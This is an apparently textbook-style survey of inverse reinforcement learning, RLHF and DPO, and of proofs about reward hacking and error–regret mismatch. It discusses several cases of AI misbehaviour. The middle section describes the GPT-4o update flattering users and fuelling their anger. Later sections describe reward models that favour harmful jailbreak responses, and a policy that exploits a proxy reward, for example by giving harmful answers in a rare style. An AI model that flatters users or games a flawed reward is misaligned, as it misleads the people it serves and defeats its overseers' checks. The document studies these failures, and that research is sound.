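When the owner steers her cleaning robot by remote control, an algorithm can look for a reward that would make her steering sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare it with a branch of economics that infers preferences in almost the same way, for example to predict how Danish drivers would respond to lower taxes on new cars. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and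 scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to copy a skill and using it to find out what a person wants. Any reward that reproduces the skill is enough for the first use, but the second requires the reward the person actually has.

An algorithm that infers a reward from behaviour needs a behavioural model, a rule for what a person with a given reward would do. The simplest model is optimality, where the person always takes a best action. A popular alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the better action.

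### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose the owner can steer the robot from the hall to its charging dock either directly or through the kitchen. Going directly is worth 5 to her. Entering the kitchen is worth 0, and going from there to the dock is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the kitchen route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she takes it.

Suppose an algorithm assigns −360 to entering the kitchen and 410 to going on to the dock. The kitchen route then returns −360 + 0.9 × 410, which is also 9, so this reward explains her steering as well as the true one does.

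The false reward comes from the true one by potential shaping, the technique that an earlier section described as a safe way to speed up training. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for the final state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is −400 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Over a complete run, the term for entering each state cancels the term for leaving it, so only the starting state's Φ remains. The total reward of every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

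In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity each behavioural model leaves even with unlimited data. An optimal owner reveals little, because she takes the kitchen route every time whether it is worth 9 or 5.1. A Boltzmann-rational owner reveals more, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers that route. If β is 0.5, she takes it 88% of the time when it is worth 9, but only 51% of the time when it is worth 5.1. Her behaviour still can't show whether the reward includes potential shaping. It also can't show how the reward for an action depends on the outcome, because only the average over the possible outcomes affects what she does.

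This leftover ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the environment in which the owner demonstrated. Recommending routes on roads that travellers already use is close to this case. The ambiguity becomes a problem when something changes, such as the discount factor. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the kitchen route is still worth 8.9 to the owner, but it returns only 4.9 under the shaped reward, so the robot goes directly to the dock.

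A change in the environment can do more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a slippery floor where a robot that steers right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives 3 points for moving straight and 0 for either diagonal, while another gives −3 for moving straight and 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they explain the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, steering right earns 3 points under the first reward and loses 3 under the second.

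Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action has different effects in the environment where a reward is learned and the one where it is used, the learned reward could give that action any average value. The proof assumes that a reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Observing a rational person in several environments reduces the ambiguity, since rewards that lead to the same behaviour on a slippery floor may lead to different behaviour on a dry one.

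### Preferences or mistakes?

So far the algorithm has known how the owner turns her preferences into actions. But real people forget things, procrastinate and misjudge odds, often in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat the problem as having two unknowns. One is the reward. The other is the "planner", their term for whatever process turns a reward into behaviour, biases included. Suppose R is a reward for which the owner's steering is ideal. At least three explanations then fit everything she does:

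- She is rational and wants what R rewards.
- She is anti-rational and her reward is −R. She always picks the worst action for getting what she wants.
- Her reward is zero everywhere. She steers as she does whatever the reward is, and no outcome matters to her.

A robot that assumes a person is fully rational treats all her mistakes as intended. One that assumes she is anti-rational, always acting against her own preferences, tries to bring about the opposite of what she seems to want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that many other explanations are possible, because any reward fits any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns her reward into actions, is strange enough.

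Observing a person in more environments doesn't show whether she is choosing the best action according to a reward R or the worst according to −R, because the two are the same action in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm already knows what she would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) briefly proves the general point that if two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only those observations fails at least half the time in one of the worlds.

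The potential losses are large. Suppose a machine must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to a person, and it has no idea which she prefers. If it always presses the left one, its regret, or loss compared with the best choice, could be 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that observation can't rule out.

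When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of the owner's behaviour contains a planner and a reward, and applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour. A program for the explanation can therefore be at most a line or so shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into a program for a bad explanation, such as "she gets 1 point for doing whatever she does, and she maximises points". The bad explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

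A sensible explanation of someone's behavior is probably longer, because it has to specify how biased the person is and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences has to separate such effects from what the person really wants. People also disagree about what is rational, and they change their answers when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence that the sensible explanation is longer, but they offer this as a conjecture and don't prove it. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which both planner and reward are reversed, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program.

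We reject the idea that the owner is anti-rational because of what we already believe about people. The result shows that an algorithm without those assumptions built in has no grounds for rejecting it.

Telling help from manipulation requires the same beliefs. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an algorithm that treats every purchase as a rational choice will conclude that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides someone's reward when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward badly. To apply this test, the system must already have the right reward.

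### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, designers pick a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper examines which errors in the three standard models still leave the learned reward with the same best policies as the true one.

| Behavioural model | Assumption about the person | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | She always takes a best action | None |
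| Boltzmann rationality | She takes better actions more often, according to the formula | Any that leave the best actions the most frequent |
| Maximal causal entropy | She maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus; others have no simple description |

If the only error is a wrong β, the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the environment.

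Discounting is a likely source of error. Behavioural scientists find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so going home now seems better.

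A naive person buys a membership and then doesn't use it. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys one, while a resolute person buys one and uses it as planned. All three have the same reward. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour with ordinary discounting would have to conclude that the naive person doesn't mind paying for nothing.

Even an algorithm that correctly models a person's bias in discounting future rewards can't always work out what she should do. Suppose a robot plans for her using ordinary discounting, which avoids preference reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where each run has a limited length, some other reward would produce the same behaviour from her but have different best policies under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when her discounting and ordinary discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

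A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward, as Skalse and Abate show in their sensitivity analysis. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, which is typical of two unrelated rewards. In 2022, before this analysis, Skalse and Abate had expected a slightly wrong discount factor to do only slight harm.

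This worst case depends on rewards that few designers would find plausible, such as −360 for entering a kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

Simulations suggest that wrong models of people matter in ordinary cases too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two ways of learning rewards from simulated people with known biases, in random environments and a driving task. One used the correct model of each bias, and the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired learning far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid may head for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. An algorithm that assumes she sees both will infer that the nearby reward is about as good or better.

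Some choices only look like mistakes, such as the inconsistent choices of someone who has to pick between incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues show that the size of these apparent errors varies from one pair of options to the next. Under a Boltzmann model with a single β, that person's even split between two options would count as evidence that they are equally good.

### What knowledge of people can add

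Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring a reward from behaviour is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. They must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

One such assumption is that a person's most frequent choice is her best one. Skalse and Abate's result for the Boltzmann model implies that this is enough to find the best policies in the environment where she acted, if the algorithm has the right discount factor and knows how actions affect the environment. The assumption rules out an owner who is anti-rational or indifferent. But it is false for people with persistent biases, such as the naive gym member, who most often chooses to go home.

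An analyst can infer more from behavior with a more detailed model of human psychology. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people weigh the quality of a decision against the effort of paying attention. Under this model, an analyst can recover some of a person's utilities from her choices without knowing her beliefs. The analyst can recover the rest only partly unless those beliefs are known. Once all the utilities are known, the analyst can also infer the person's beliefs, including false ones, from her choices.

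A robot can also use a person's attention to decide what to ask for. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot's model allows for people who demonstrate some features carefully and neglect others. If the owner thought only about dust while steering, the robot can request another demonstration that attends to fragile objects, and rely more on that demonstration when learning about them. The researchers set the attention levels using simulated feedback, so real people may fit the model less well.

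Small errors in a model of how people behave needn't do much harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose behaviour is either more random or less random than the algorithm assumes. Her resulting shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the limit to a quarter. The analysis requires that a reward close to the true one explains her behaviour, which may not be the case if she has systematic biases.

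In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any behavioural model will be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They report that researchers who tried to learn people's biases from data ran into serious practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or biased people assumes they behave in a fixed way, although someone new to a task gets better at it.

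A more basic objection is that there may be no fixed reward to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a social norm that people learn, and preferences as products of experience and social interaction. It argues that this explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions than utility maximisation does. As in the explanation where the owner's reward is zero, behaviour doesn't come from maximising anything. But people can value things even if those values don't generate their behaviour, so the theory casts more doubt on inferring values from behaviour than on whether people have values.

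The most direct way to separate preferences from mistakes is to ask people what they want. The proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* allows this, because reliable statements of preference can distinguish worlds that passive observation can't. But answering is also behaviour. An anti-rational owner would say the opposite of what she wants, so an algorithm that learns from answers still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

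## What is lost when a reward is fitted to people's judgements?

To learn what people want, chatbot developers ask them which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the answers into a reward and trains the chatbot to maximize it. The reward reproduces the raters' mistakes and combines all their opinions into one score.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

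*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good responses. They then ask people to compare responses, because people usually find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. In one example from a public dataset, a rater compares two answers to the question of who the South African president is. The rater prefers the one that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source to the one that says only "Jacob Zuma".

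Next, developers train a reward model on these choices. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r. The Bradley–Terry formula links these numbers to choices:

P(rater prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. This is the Boltzmann model from the previous section, applied to two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 75% of raters prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. As with utilities, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

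In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with the KL penalty described earlier. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1, as in the earlier example with three outputs.

### The reward hidden in a policy

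Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative since 2023, does without a separate reward model. It runs the rule above backwards. If the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), then one can recover r by comparing the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

r(response) = β × ln(π(response) / π₀(response)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when two responses are compared. The rest is the "implicit reward" in the narrower sense mentioned in the first section. If β is 0.1, a response that has become twice as likely has an implicit reward of 0.07, and one that has become half as likely has −0.07. DPO puts these values into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula's predictions fit the raters' choices.

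The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how likely the response is. A response that rises from 1% to 2% has a higher implicit reward than one that falls from 60% to 50%, though the chatbot still gives the second far more often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) concludes that DPO's derivation assumes a well-aligned starting policy. That conclusion seems too strong. With unlimited data and a policy that can take any form, DPO and RLHF have the same solution, and both can leave a preferred response rare.

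A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that because of this limit, DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

In one example, three responses are worth 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts out giving each a third of the time. Raising the policy's single adjustable number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the number to fit them. With β = 2, the probabilities become about 51%, 19% and 31%, so the best response is less likely than before and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. RLHF would move the number the other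 way, because a separate reward model would learn that the second response is the best.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well the implicit reward ranks responses it wasn't trained on. They trained both kinds of reward on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The table gives the average share of pairs each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

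| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97% | 97% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 99% | 52% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Razin and colleagues argue that this happens because the implicit reward depends more on exact wording than a separate reward model does. Training can make one response more probable while making a paraphrase of it less probable. In a simpler experiment, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still got every pair right, while the implicit reward got only about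 2% right.

Another experiment tested the rival explanation that a DPO model struggles because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99% of the time, although the model never produced a valid route.

Later work supports the general pattern. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, compared two models built on the same base. The separate reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, against 55.4% for DPO's implicit reward. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found separate preference models more accurate on responses that a policy had generated itself. But the implicit reward did better than the separate model when Razin and colleagues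 moved from chat to maths and code. Better ranking also doesn't always produce a better policy, as the next section explains. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the right answer.

### Raters reward what they can see

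Both methods depend on the raters' choices. A rater who can't name South Africa's president may well prefer the longer, more careful response, whichever name it contains. The reward model then learns to score length and caution highly. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many considerations into one score.

Agreeing with the user is another such trait. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. In the best-documented case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

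OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy because they can favour agreeable responses. It didn't report how much each change contributed.

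OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly during training, they will probably do the same in a trial.

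Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training amplifies a bias towards agreeing with users. Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point above every correction. The effect depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, so the chatbot then agrees 40% of the time. If β is 0.5, it agrees 65% of the time. A chatbot that was confident of the facts and started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with β at 1.

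Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias by adding a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers had a chatbot write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. The figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy, because the researchers built the prompts around mistakes and generated the scored responses specifically to agree with the user or correct them.

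Training can also make a chatbot agree more often even when agreement scores lower on average than correction. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing responses with the same correction. For nine of the ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, but the tenth is so dangerous that 99% prefer the correction. The nine then each score 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.6 below it, so agreement scores about 0.09 less than the correction on average. But training can steer the chatbot away from the dangerous response and towards the other nine. With β at 1, a chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training, choosing equally among the ten, will agree 25% of the time afterwards.

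Raters may favour responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kind or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs make sycophancy worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the response, since nobody outside the conversation checks the belief. This conjecture is untested, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from explicit rules or other AI models. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI judge has its own blind spots and biases, which the trained chatbot can learn to exploit.

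### One score for many people

Raters also disagree because they want different things. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent these differences, because it gives each response one score and treats disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is essentially the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

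Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A. If the developers remove C from the data, A comes first, with a reward 0.41 above B's. C is nobody's favourite, but including it changes which of the other two the chatbot learns to give. A also comes first, even with C included, if raters compare A with B much more often than they compare the other pairs.

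Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A wins.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Whether it is the better choice depends on how strongly each group feels, which comparisons don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing this information, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out because 80% of users prefer that.

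There is a proof that no method that sees only comparisons can always rank options by average utility. The fitted reward does rank options correctly if people's utilities differ from the average only by random noise with the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant case fails this condition because people disagree much more about one option than about the others. Average utility isn't an obvious ideal, since it requires comparing different people's utilities and can give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

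The same merging happens when raters follow different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
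|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction each comparison was based on. It scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks, since a response that complies is often the more "helpful" one.

A prompt can supply some of the missing context. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, each prompt makes clear which of four responses in different styles would suit the user, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, so results with real users might differ.

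OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Similarly, Gans argues from economic theory that RLHF improves a model when everyone has the same objective and the reward matches it. When objectives differ or may change, training on one fixed weighting of them makes the model less useful to people who would weight them differently.

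### Are preferences values?

Even a reward that perfectly represented every rater's preferences might not represent what the raters value. In the sycophancy episode, for example, a user who valued honesty could still have enjoyed flattery, given it a thumbs-up, and later wished that the chatbot had told her the truth. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of the content of human values. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

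Spizzirri points out that a rater's choice of one response might express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in each case. The system can also change people's preferences. In one of his examples, an assistant always asks for consent, but its users have grown so attached to it that they approve things they would otherwise refuse. A reward based on their approval would still be high.

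One could reply that people's judgements are still the best evidence of their values, because no instrument measures values directly and someone has to judge whether a written principle or a social standard is a good one. Judgements also exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. Expert testers had been uneasy about it, and the feedback OpenAI reviewed after the release helped convince it that something was wrong. Even the thumbs-down ratings were informative, since OpenAI says they usually mean something went wrong.

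This reply is a convincing defence of collecting judgements, but not of maximising a score fitted to them. People can discount a judgement when they learn that the rater was misinformed, flattered or in a hurry. OpenAI could have done this when its testers' doubts conflicted with users' ratings, though it initially made the wrong choice. The training algorithm receives only the reward model's score, and it raises that score whether the judgements behind it were careful or careless.

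## How accurate must a proxy be before it is safe to maximise?

Designers can't remove every error from a proxy, but they might hope that a sufficiently accurate one is safe to maximise. Whether this is true depends on how we measure accuracy. We could ask whether the proxy ranks policies correctly, how large its average error is, how often it disagrees with true utility, or how much information about people's preferences it contains. Researchers have proved a theorem about each measure.

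### Rankings that never reverse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true utility function "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy but lowers true utility. Pairs that tie under either function don't count. If no pair is ranked in opposite orders, the two functions are unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower true utility.

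In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its score is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never scores higher than two |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than one |
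| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen, which is worth more |

The two safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

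Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy has this problem when the system can use any policy, including randomised ones. The only exceptions are trivial proxies, which give every policy the same score, and equivalent proxies, which rank all policies exactly as true utility does.

The proof is short if the system can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose a non-trivial proxy and true utility are unhackable. Some policy must then be best on both, because otherwise switching from the best policy on one to the best on the other would raise one score and lower the other. Some policy must be worst on both for the same reason. We can rescale both functions so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a third policy scores 0.7 on true utility but only 0.3 on the proxy. Tossing a coin between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both,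 so it beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on true utility. To avoid such reversals, every policy must have the same rescaled score on both functions, so the proxy can differ from true utility only in its scale and zero point.

Many systems can't mix policies in this way, because their actions depend only on the current situation. A robot in a corridor that can't remember a coin toss has to choose left or right again at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds, because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. It also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

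When the policies are limited to a finite list, Skalse and colleagues show how to find an unhackable proxy for any true utility function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The method gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed but didn't state. If each policy is treated as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. The paper also proves that planning with an inaccurate model of the environment can cause similar reversals even when the reward is exact. In that case, limiting the policies to a finite list doesn't always help.

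Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is nearly always hackable as a proxy for everything people value. But they concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do enormous good. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would rank that policy too low.

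*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker standard, which requires a proxy to correlate with true utility on the behaviour of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves true utility lower than under the base policy. The proxy in the earlier example with three outputs is hackable in this sense, even though it correlated highly with true utility before training.

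### Low error on the data, high regret

Developers can check a learned reward by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when low error guarantees low regret. They express error as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A reward model with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret, which they call an error–regret mismatch. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to regret below a chosen limit L.

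If the data include every possible action in every state, a small enough ε is always safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the condition as

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

The range of J is the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies, and the range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D_min is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data.

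Suppose there are a million such combinations and the regret must stay below 0.1. D_min is then at most one in a million. The range of J can't exceed the range of R divided by (1 − γ), so the parts of the formula before D_min come to at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. The permitted error is therefore at most 0.71 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Even if the data are spread evenly, giving a single combination the highest reward instead of the lowest would raise the average error to 10⁻⁶, about 14 times the limit. A million combinations isn't many, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words already allows a million two-word replies to a single prompt.

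A reward model with a larger error may still be safe, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition. But Fluri and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a general guarantee of this form couldn't permit much more error.

In Fluri's example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model learns from many refusals and many ordinary harmful answers. But harmful answers can be written in countless styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, hardly ever appear in the data. If answers with cat emojis make up 0.1% of the data, a reward model can give all of them the top score and still have an average error of at most 0.001. A chatbot that maximises this reward will explain how to build a bomb in that style.

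The developers could add more cat-emoji answers to the data, but that leaves a smaller share for other styles. Suppose they accept an average error of up to ε = 0.01, and 200 policies with unacceptable regret each give harmful answers in a different style. The shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style gets no more than 0.5% of the data. A reward model can give that style the top score and stay within the permitted error, so no data distribution is safe. In general, this happens if at least 1/ε policies have unacceptable regret and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state.

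This is compatible with the guarantee for small errors. For any data that cover everything, some error is small enough to be safe, but if developers choose the acceptable error first, there may be no data that make it safe. Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for whether data are safe when training has no penalty for changing the policy. But running it requires the true reward, which would make a reward model unnecessary.

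A KL penalty does not remove the problem. As an earlier section explained, the ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose β is 1 and the starting policy gives one harmful response once in a million times. If the reward model scores this response 16 points above all others, its probability rises to about 90%. Yet only about two in a million pairs of sampled responses contain it, so the reward model would still predict raters' choices almost perfectly. Fluri and colleagues prove that data sampled from the starting policy are unsafe for RLHF if, for every prompt, that policy is sufficiently unlikely to give some bad response. They also show that training with a penalty improves on the starting policy if the data cover every prompt and response, the error is small enough, and there is room for improvement.

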